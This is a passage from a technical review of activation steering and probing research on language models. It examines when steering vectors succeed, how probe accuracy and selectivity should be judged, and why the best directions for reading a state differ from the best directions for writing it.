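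A shift in the mean is also weak evidence of whether the model still distinguishes between inputs. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), a fixed steering strength made four models significantly more likely to read sentences pragmatically, for example by taking "some" to mean "not all". But the ranking of sentences by how often a model read them this way before steering did not predict their ranking afterwards. The paper describes the shift as relatively homogeneous across sentences. A perfectly even shift would have kept the ranking the same, so the sentences must have responded differently or reached a ceiling.

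Side effects need to be measured separately. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the model, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Steering in random directions hardly changed the scores.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Because single inputs respond so differently, it would help to predict which ones will respond well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) both report that some geometric measures of the activations predict which behaviours are steerable. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome of each steering attempt after the model had written only a few tokens.

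Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered responses by combining 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models, two kinds of steering vector and many strengths. They left out cases where the model already showed the concept without steering. Another language model sorted the responses into three groups: under-steered, where the concept is missing; successful, where the concept is present and the answer still makes sense; and over-steered, where the answer no longer makes sense. As strength increased, the success rate first rose and then fell. The best range of strengths differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

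The table gives success rates in percent for mean-difference vectors. The rates pool results from all the strengths tried, including some far too weak or too strong.

| Model | Surface features, such as emojis | Style, such as a formal tone | Persona, topic or overall form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 21 | 20 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture surface features less well than more abstract concepts. Another possible explanation is that the surface features are harder to produce. Some of them, such as "response with exactly 3 bullet points" and "response in exactly 2 sentences", require the model to count, whereas a response can be formal in many ways. A model could represent bullet points well and still write the wrong number of them.

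To predict which of the three outcomes will follow, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens, then run the same text through the model without steering. Since the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering. A classifier built from decision trees makes the prediction from these differences at several layers, along with the vector's length and strength. The most useful predictors were how closely the steered activations, and the change in them, pointed along the steering vector.

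The classifier's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three outcomes. The F1 score for an outcome combines how often the classifier is right when it predicts that outcome with the share of actual cases it finds. For mean-difference vectors, macro-F1 was about 0.8 on concepts from the training set and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 new ones. For vectors taken from a probe's weights, it was 0.65 to 0.69 on the new concepts.

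The variation between inputs is therefore partly predictable. But a classifier given only the vector's length and strength already scored 0.50 to 0.64 on new concepts, so much of the prediction comes from recognising strengths that are too low or too high. The full classifier identified about 90% of the over-steered responses. It was worst at separating successes from under-steering, the distinction that matters most for telling whether an edit has taken effect, and misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as under-steered.

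The predictions are still useful for choosing a strength. Trying the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt and concept achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search and generated 11% as many tokens. A prompt that doesn't respond at one strength can respond at another, so a study that uses a single fixed strength will overestimate how many prompts are unresponsive.

The success of steering is easier to predict when there is only one short answer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) checks whether the activation of the generated answer lies on the target side of the boundary between the two class means. In multiple-choice tests, the result closely matched whether steering had worked. In longer, open-ended responses, the relationship varied widely between behaviours and models.

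### Steering a search with many steps

An edit only needs to favour the right letter to succeed on a multiple-choice question. In a task with many steps, the model must make a series of choices that differ from problem to problem, and a fixed direction may contain no information specific to any of them.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* using ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. In a smaller version with the numbers 2, 3 and 50 and a target of 103, multiplying 2 by 50 is a good first move because adding 3 then finishes the puzzle. Adding 2 and 3 is a bad first move because 5 and 50 cannot make 103, so the player would have to go back to reach the target.

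A transformer with 3 million parameters, trained to write out its search, including the moves it takes back, solved 71% of new puzzles. Probes could predict from its activations whether the current position was still solvable and whether the final answer would be right. For the final answer, the probes did better than chance early in the search, and near the end they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time.

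Nwadike and colleagues then tried to steer the model towards solvable positions and correct answers. They took directions from the probes' weights and from differences between means. For final answers, they also optimised a vector directly to make a correct answer more likely. The table shows three results for steering attention heads, each on 256 puzzles that the model also attempted without steering.

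| Direction for a correct final answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, applied to all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

None of these differences is convincing. A coin tossed eight times gives at least five heads 36% of the time, so 5 against 3 could easily be luck. But the first two results make a gain of much more than three percentage points unlikely in those settings. Steering towards solvable positions was no better. It rarely changed whether the next position was solvable, and when it did, the change could be in either direction. Steering at every step changed more answers but mostly made them worse.

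The choice of edit may explain part of the failure, since Nwadike and colleagues tested each strength on only 16 puzzles. The labels may also contain errors. The paper gives 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a position from which 425 can't be reached, but it can: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This could be a slip in one illustration, but if the labels used to train the probes have similar errors, the directions for solvable positions are less accurate than they could be.

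The edit might also fail with accurate labels for a simpler reason, which is that a position's solvability doesn't determine which move is right. The right move might be a multiplication in one puzzle and a subtraction in the next, but the steering vector is the same in both. The activations could therefore represent solvability very well without giving later layers anything they can use to choose a move. By contrast, when the edit changes a board position or a hidden bit, the new value and the rules together determine what the model should do next.

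### Choosing attention heads by what a probe can read

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) also built directions from right and wrong answers, but got large improvements on some tasks. They told three models to answer mathematics problems without showing their work. For each attention head, they took the difference between its mean output before right answers and its mean output before wrong ones, then steered eight heads along these directions.

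The choice of heads mattered a lot. An existing method picks the heads from which a probe can best predict whether the answer will be correct. COMPASS instead estimates how much each head's direction would raise the scores of the tokens that usually begin correct answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Heads steered | Direction | Accuracy |
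|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.8% |
| Eight most decodable | Correctness | 23.6% |
| Eight at random from the layers COMPASS selects | Correctness | 41.1% |
| Eight with largest estimated effect | Correctness | 45.0% |
| Eight with largest estimated effect | Random | 39.7% |

The loss of 17 points is far too large to be due to chance. The gain of about four is less certain, because the sampling error on each accuracy is about two points and the unsteered score is 42.4% in another table in the paper. The contrast is clearer in Qwen3-4B, where choosing the most decodable heads lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 30.6%, while choosing by estimated effect raised it to about 78%.

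Even if a probe can predict correctness well from an attention head, steering that head may work badly. For example, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions in attention heads that separate examples with and without a concept very well, yet suppress the concept when added. *IDEEA* (2026) recommends avoiding heads whose probes are no better than guessing, since their directions are mostly noise. That advice may still be sound, but steering the remaining heads won't necessarily help.

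Steering decodable heads can also help. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it raised Llama's accuracy from 66.8% to 73.8%, although COMPASS reached 83.7%. Depth may account for some of the difference between the methods, because decodable heads can come from any layer, whereas COMPASS considers only a band of late layers.

COMPASS favours heads that make the model start its answer with "To", because right answers most often began with that word and wrong ones with a dollar sign. In the examples that Dutta and colleagues give, the steered model then writes a short derivation instead of a bare answer. The improvements therefore probably don't come from setting a state of "being correct". The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for a Qwen model also worked mainly through the word "To". Dutta and colleagues changed the heads and the direction in their controls, but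 they didn't test simply starting the answer with "To", which would have shown how much the steering adds beyond that word.

If the benefit comes from writing out steps, it should be larger on tasks where writing them out helps more. Prompting Llama to reason step by step raises its accuracy by 16.6 points on GSM8K but by only 4.6 on MATH-500. COMPASS raises it by 16.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH-500. Dividing the COMPASS gains by the prompting gains gives normalised effects of 1.02 and 0.61. Much of the difference between the COMPASS gains on the two tasks therefore reflects how much step-by-step prompting helps on each.

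This may also explain why similar directions helped Llama but not the ChainSearch model. Llama could already solve many of the problems by working through them, but its prompt told it not to. The ChainSearch model was already writing out every step, so steering could not help by making it work through the problems.

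## How the quality of a state representation is measured

Probe accuracy alone is not enough to judge a representation, because steering the attention heads where a probe is most accurate can make a model's answers worse. Researchers also compare the probe with a control, examine the geometry of the activations, or use the model's own output step in place of a probe.

### Probe accuracy and selectivity

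Probe accuracy is the share of new activations for which the probe gives the right value. It depends on the probe as well as the activations, because a probe with enough capacity can learn the task itself. For example, if "dog" is nearly always a noun, a part-of-speech probe can usually label it correctly by detecting the word and applying a memorised label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. The model can't have encoded these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The measure is

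selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

They tested it on ELMo, an older language model. The table gives the results in percent.

| Probe for parts of speech | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
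| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The three probes on layer 1 are equally accurate, but the largest one scores almost as well on meaningless labels. Layer 1 gives higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, possibly because a word's identity is easier to read in layer 1.

Low selectivity can mean that the real labels are hard to read or just that the words are easy to recognise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical links, which depend more on the rest of the sentence than on the word itself. Selectivity for both still rose steadily as the model trained, so a negative value doesn't mean the model had learned nothing about them.

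A control task works only if the probe can use the same shortcut on it as on the real task. In state tracking, the most likely shortcut is often the position in the sequence, because some values are more common at certain steps. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which keeps the mix of labels at each position. On three state-tracking tasks, the control probes did no better than guessing from the position, while the real probes were right 94% to 100% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat their controls.

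Control probes can also overturn a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for the colour of an object had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in each of six models, but the control probes did as well or better in all six. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for letter counts, argues that a control is unnecessary when all the test words are new, because memorised labels are then useless. New test words rule out memorisation but not other shortcuts. For example, longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could do fairly well using length alone.

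*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) shows that results can also be misleading when the probe is too powerful or too simple. A powerful enough probe can extract anything that someone could work out from the sentence, so its accuracy is little evidence about the model. A very simple probe does best on a representation that records only which word is present, and does worse on BERT's activations.

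Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring accuracy across a range of complexity, for instance by limiting the rank of the probe's weight matrix. They keep the probes for which no alternative is both simpler and more accurate, and use the area under the resulting curve as the score. Even by this measure, fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, seemed to encode grammar better than BERT. They attribute this to the labelling tasks being too easy, and on a harder task, parsing whole sentences, BERT scored much higher. A task used to probe for a state can also be too easy. In the walk that Shih and colleagues used, counting moves is enough to find the visible coordinate, so a probe for that coordinate cannot show that a model tracks the order of the moves.

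None of these corrections shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares directions for capitulation, or giving in under pressure, in three models. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although even the lower score was clearly better than chance. Removing one with a score of 0.778 made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. A statistically significant probe score is evidently not enough to show that the model uses a direction, but three models are too few to determine what score would be.

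Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the best layer for steering. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer was 0.004 in one set-up and 0.64 in another.

### Evidence spread over several positions

A probe usually reads one activation at a time, but the evidence for a state may be spread over several positions. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) uses stories in which four people carry three objects between six rooms. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is now in the garden, although no sentence mentions this. Liu recorded an activation from Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence and tried to decode every object's location at that point.

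| Decoder | Object locations correct |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one activation | 42.0% |
| Small network on one activation | 46.2% |
| Small network, plus a fixed tendency for states to persist | 67.4% |
| Small network, plus changes of state that depend on the current sentence | 98.1% |
| The same decoder on input embeddings instead of activations | 98.5% |

The decoders in the last four rows predict where each person is and who is holding each object, then use a fixed rule to work out where the objects are. The rise from 46.2% to 98.1% shows that a low score on single activations doesn't mean the information is missing. Using later sentences in the story explains little of the rise, since a version that used only the sentences up to that point still reached 97.3%.

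But the decoder did no better with the model's activations than with the input embeddings (last row), so the 98.1% is not evidence that the model tracks the objects. Input embeddings are the vectors for the tokens before the first layer, so the model has not yet computed anything from them. The decoder recovered the state from them by keeping its own record from sentence to sentence. Liu acknowledges that the decoder's structure and training contribute to the high score.

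A researcher cannot edit a state in the model if only the decoder assembles it. Tang and colleagues found that a model combined the evidence about a box only when the question arrived. In such a case, a low score on single activations is correct, because no single activation holds the state.

### Separation and agreement

Steering usually adds the difference between two class means, so another way to judge a representation is to check how well that one direction fits individual examples. Directional agreement starts from pairs of prompts, one with the target behaviour and one without:

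directional agreement = average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector

Suppose the differences for two pairs are (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average, the steering vector, is (3, 0) because the second components cancel out. Its cosine similarity with each difference is 0.6.

The discriminability index, d′, measures how well the two classes separate along the steering vector:

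d′ = distance between the class means / √(average of the two class variances)

If the means are 4 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 4. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a cut halfway between the means would put about 2% of examples on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 4 instead, d′ is 1 and the cut would put about 31% on the wrong side.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) calculated both measures for 36 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues used. They worked with one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. The share of anti-steerable questions ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

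*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun's master's thesis, extends this work and explains why agreement matters. When the differences point in many directions, they cancel and leave a short steering vector. The differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, agreement would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

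The same cancellation makes part of the correlation automatic. These tests don't rescale the steering vectors, so a dataset with low agreement gets a shorter vector and therefore weaker steering. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would remove this effect. The share of anti-steerable questions is better evidence because it depends on which way the margin moves, not how far.

The thesis also contains evidence that high agreement does not ensure effective steering. Braun built the vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples before the question. These additions raised agreement, presumably because every pair then differed in the same added text. But no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and with every type, 29% to 43% of questions were anti-steerable. Agreement can help predict which datasets are steerable, but it does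 not reliably identify the best vector for a given dataset.

Braun then measured d′ along directions found by two kinds of trained classifier. Even the least steerable datasets separated almost completely. This is expected, because each dataset provided only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training data, whatever the labels, when there are more dimensions than examples. For one of the classifiers, d′ did not correlate significantly with d′ along the steering vector. Separation is therefore more informative when measured along the steering vector, or on examples the classifier has not seen.

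*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* repeats the comparison with six models and 38 datasets, and adds a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of steering vector)² / (total variance of one class + total variance of the other)

Unlike d′, this measure counts variation in every direction. The paper also tests manifold capacity, which is higher when the two classes stay separable in fewer random dimensions, and intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions the differences effectively occupy. The table shows linear correlations with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer.

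| Measure | Range over six models | Allowing for dataset | Allowing for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The two simplest measures predict best, and the relationship also holds in models other than Llama. To find out what these measures reflect, the researchers made artificial data with a known true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. This suggests that the ratio measures how accurate the estimated direction is, so a low value could come from poor examples or from a poor representation in the model.

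The distance between the class means is much less useful if it ignores variation within each class. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and steering success across 50 behaviours.

All this evidence is correlational. Braun points out that good separation and successful steering could both result from something else, such as the model having a consistent linear representation of the behaviour. The positive results also come only from multiple-choice questions.

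### Linear accessibility

The logit lens needs no trained probe, so it can't learn the task by itself. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa uses it to calculate a score for each layer:

linear accessibility = share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first

Two more measures are meant to explain why steering fails:

probe gap = accuracy of a nonlinear probe − linear accessibility

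perturbation sensitivity = size of the change in the output logits / size of a small random change to the activation

The nonlinear probe is a small network that adjusts the activation before passing it to the model's output step. To measure sensitivity, Billa changes the activation by 1% of its length in each of ten random directions and averages the results. The nonlinear probe's accuracy and the linear accessibility together define three regimes.

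| Nonlinear probe | Linear accessibility | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The activation does not yet represent the concept | No steering method works |
| High | Low | The concept is present, but the output step can't read it | Adding a mean difference fails, but nonlinear methods may work |
| High | High | The concept lines up with the output step | Adding a mean difference works |

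Billa first tested five sets of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They covered arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. In all five, accessibility was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, accessibility had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 with the effect of steering, measured as the increase in the target answer's probability. Both quantities rise with depth, and correcting for this left a pooled correlation of 0.51. Sensitivity was lower where steering worked, but it also mostly falls with depth, and the depth correction covers only accessibility.

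Steering at the most accessible layer gave the best or nearly the best result in four of the five sets. In the geography set, the most accessible layer was the last one, where steering did almost nothing. Excluding the last layer solved the problem.

A trained linear probe, by contrast, was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the two increases were much closer, at 0.113 and 0.130. Billa describes the probe as separating two groups. If these were the prompts with the target answer and all the others, always guessing "other" would have been 88% to 99% accurate, so the probe's accuracy may be less impressive than it appears.

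The nonlinear probe has a different weakness, which is that it has no control task. For sequences, it answered more than half the prompts correctly at layer 1. It may have learned for itself that Thursday follows Wednesday, much as Liu's decoder learned to track objects. The model may therefore not yet have computed some of the concepts in the middle regime. A large gap also doesn't prove that the encoding is nonlinear, because a concept could be encoded linearly, along a direction that the output step doesn't read.

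### Predicting which concepts are steerable

Billa compared concepts by their highest accessibility at any layer to predict whether each could be steered at all. The rank correlation between this peak accessibility and steering was only 0.18 across the original sets of prompts. This is a rough estimate, since the reported p-value of 0.54 implies only about 14 data points. The sets also differed in their wording and in the number of possible answers.

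Billa therefore built 25 controlled families, each with two possible answers, classes of equal size and consistent templates. In Gemma, across the 24 families with steering results, a family's peak accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 with its largest steering effect. Across five Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. The table shows some of the results for Gemma.

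| Possible answers | Peak accessibility | Largest increase in target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| day / night | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| big / small | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| round / flat | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Much of the correlation in Gemma comes from families where both peak accessibility and the effect of steering are close to zero. Twelve of the 24 families had a peak accessibility below 0.1, and steering never raised the target's probability by more than 0.024 in any of them. Among the other 12, the correlation was 0.52, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 8% of the time. The low-scoring families show that near-zero accessibility is a good predictor that this kind of steering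 will fail, but they provide little evidence about whether a moderately accessible concept is easier to steer than a slightly accessible one.

The correlation above 0.1 was similar in Pythia-2.8B (0.50) but was 0.84 to 0.93 in Llama and the two Qwen models, so the zeros don't explain everything. Billa links the stronger results to larger models, although Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the five, had the highest figure. Each of these correlations is based on only 9 to 14 families.

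The clearest exception in Gemma is the pair "even" and "odd", which shows a tiny effect despite moderate accessibility because its steering vector does not point towards the word "odd". Billa also discusses "he" and "she" as a failure, with an increase of 0.012, but the results table lists 0.151, the third-largest effect.

### How much of the score is competence

Accessibility also depends on whether the model can answer the question. The lens found the right answer in 47% to 95% of cases, depending on the set, when Gemma answered correctly, and in 0% to 17% when Gemma was wrong. Billa suggests that accessibility is necessary for a correct output, but it usually peaked at layer 23 or 24, where the model's computation is almost finished, so the lens is mostly reading off the answer that the model is about to give. In Mamba, which has a different design, peak accessibility for sequences was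 0.770 and the model's accuracy was 77.0%.

Low accessibility can mean that the model represents the state badly or that it can't do the task. A study that uses accessibility to measure representation quality is therefore also partly measuring task difficulty.

The way Billa measures steering makes this worse. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that for small edits

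change in a concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the output changes in response to the edit, and alignment is how well that change favours the concept's tokens. Responsiveness is √(P × (1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens before the edit, so it is small when the model was very unlikely to use them.

If a vector raises the target's logit by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, a target with a probability of 30% rises to 54%, but one at 0.1% rises to only 0.27%. In four models, Shafran and Geva found that the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely received about 94.5% of the probability that steering added, as long as the text stayed fluent. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit comes mainly from the prompt rather than the steering vector.

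A model that can't answer a question usually gives the right token a low probability. This lowers both the accessibility and the increase that steering can achieve, so the two would be correlated even if representation quality made no difference. Measuring the change in the margin, as Braun and colleagues did, would avoid the effect of a low starting probability.

Accessibility measured in one model also predicts steering in another. Accessibility in Gemma had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Qwen-7B and 0.88 in Llama-8B, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for those models' own accessibility. Billa recommends using a small model to screen concepts with less compute, which seems sensible. But the correlations across models also suggest that accessibility largely reflects something the models share, such as how easy the questions are or how strongly the wording invites a particular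 answer.

Other measures can also give low scores because the model failed at the task. In the multiple-choice pairs that Braun and colleagues used, the activation at the letter "A" or "B" can represent a behaviour only if the model has linked the letter to its option. If the question is too hard for the model to do this, agreement and separation will be low. A probe for the correct state will also do badly where the model has computed the wrong state.

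### Whether the score predicts a change of state

High accessibility may be a better predictor of whether adding a vector will shift the output directly than of whether it will change the model's state. Steering in Gemma worked best at layers 22 to 24, which leaves few later layers to compute anything from an edited state. Billa's explanation also relies on the output step rather than on a state. It treats that step as approximately linear, so adding a vector that the step maps to "Paris" makes "Paris" more likely.

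In a demonstration, Billa steered Gemma from London towards Paris. With the edit at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of edit at the middle layer had no effect. The layer 22 edit may have changed the location the model represents, or it may only have made the word "Paris" more likely. The main experiments leave the same ambiguity, because every answer is a single token and the model never has to apply another operation.

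Billa also tested refusal, which involves longer answers. Each layer was scored by how well its activations for harmful and harmless requests separated, and these scores had a correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering. This result supports separation as a measure, but it isn't evidence for the logit lens. The lens can also miss useful directions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports function vectors that steer a model even where the lens can't decode the answer.

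## When a state can be read but not written, and the reverse

Researchers often use a probe's direction as a steering vector, since both are directions in activation space. But the best direction for reading a state can differ from the best one for writing it, because activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the state, and a probe becomes more accurate by correcting for that variation.

### Why the two directions differ

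Suppose an activation has only two numbers. East-facing prompts average (2, 0) and west-facing prompts average (−2, 0), so only the first number depends on the robot's heading. Within each class, both numbers also vary with other things, such as sentence length. Each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together.

A probe along the mean difference, (4, 0), uses only the first number. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the probe scores a random east-facing prompt above a random west-facing one 90% of the time. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first raises this to 98%. The second number contains no information about the heading, but it indicates how much of the first number comes from the shared variation.

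Steering along this better probe raises the first number and lowers the second. But among real activations of the same class, those with a higher probe score have a higher first number and, on average, the same second number. If later layers use only the first number, the part of the steering that lowers the second has no effect.

Which direction steers better depends on what the later layers use, as well as on the geometry. If those layers also subtracted 0.8 times the second number, a push of length 1 along the probe would change their result by 1.28, compared with 1 for an equal push along the mean difference.

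Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions that runs from one kind to the other:

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference, rescaled to length 1

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, and increasing λ reduces the covariance's effect on the direction. At λ = 0, the direction is the covariance-adjusted discriminant, the best possible probe when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 5 in the example.

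| λ | Direction in the example | Pairs the probe ranks correctly | Change in first number for a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.78, −0.62) | 98% | 0.78 |
| τ | (0.93, −0.37) | 96% | 0.93 |
| 10τ | (1.00, −0.07) | 91% | 1.00 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 90% | 1.00 |

### Reading and writing at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions from this family for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They scored reading by the share of pairs a probe ranks correctly, and steering by how much it changed the margin between true and false answers or between positive and negative words.

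Applying a direction more strongly increases all its effects, so the strengths were set to give every direction an equally large side effect. The side effect was measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This keeps a direction from appearing more effective just because it disturbs the model more, at least on neutral text.

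The table shows where each use worked best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ divided by the effect of the mean difference. In most cases, λ = τ is close to the best probe.

| Concept and model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Relative effect at τ | Relative effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
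| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. The best probes ranked 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference.

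A flaw in the main experiment is that the probe and the steering used different texts. For sentiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, whereas the steering prompt had 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". The matched-text control addresses this by applying the probe to the steering prompt itself. The best directions for reading and steering still differed in all six combinations, but other results changed. In the main experiment, a direction between the two extremes had steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the mean difference on new data. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

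The mean difference isn't always a good choice, either. For truthfulness in Gemma, the matched prompts left out an instruction. This cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds, and the direction at τ then steered 30% better. A sweep over layers supported the general pattern in 59 of 60 cases, but ties also counted as support.

To explain the pattern, Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. The directions at τ had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the side-effect limit allowed pushes along them to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as a push along the mean difference. With these figures, the assumption predicted the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 across directions. It underestimated the effects in Gemma and some of those for sentiment, so other parts of the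 push must matter there.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether either kind of direction works in another model. They fitted a linear map between two models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector is a shift in activations, so they passed it through the map to the second model. Because a probe scores activations, they instead mapped the second model's activations back into the first model's space and applied the probe there.

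Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a smaller share than the probe kept. However, the comparisons come from only three models, and nine of the 12 were inconclusive under criteria set in advance.

The share kept by the transferred probe also looks larger because the original probes were close to perfect. If a model's own probe ranks 97% of pairs correctly and a transferred one ranks 90% correctly, the transferred probe keeps 85% of the above-chance performance but only 68% of d′, a measure of the separation between the classes. Measured by d′, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in nine of the 12 comparisons. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse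 than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

### A reasoning failure that steering does not fix

In a further experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions. For wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, this raised the refusal rate by 18 to 44 percentage points. But when the models sometimes gave the right answer, it corrected only 3% to 11% of their wrong ones, compared with 6% to 9% for random directions.

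Ming Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar limit with medical exam questions. (This is not the Liu who decoded the stories about people and objects.) Liu calls an error "overthinking" if the model answers the question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets it wrong in a long attempt.

A probe on the last token of Llama-3.1-8B's finished response distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a modest improvement on the 66.7% that always guessing "other" would score. The probe found only 34% of the overthinking errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 62.3%, although the abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy. Another probe was better at separating overthinking errors from correct answers, with 81.5% accuracy.

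Liu tried 29 steering configurations, varying the vector, layers, strength and number of dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Steering with vectors for specific kinds of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). In three conditions that Liu reran, the edits did change 38% to 56% of answers. The same code also worked for steering refusals.

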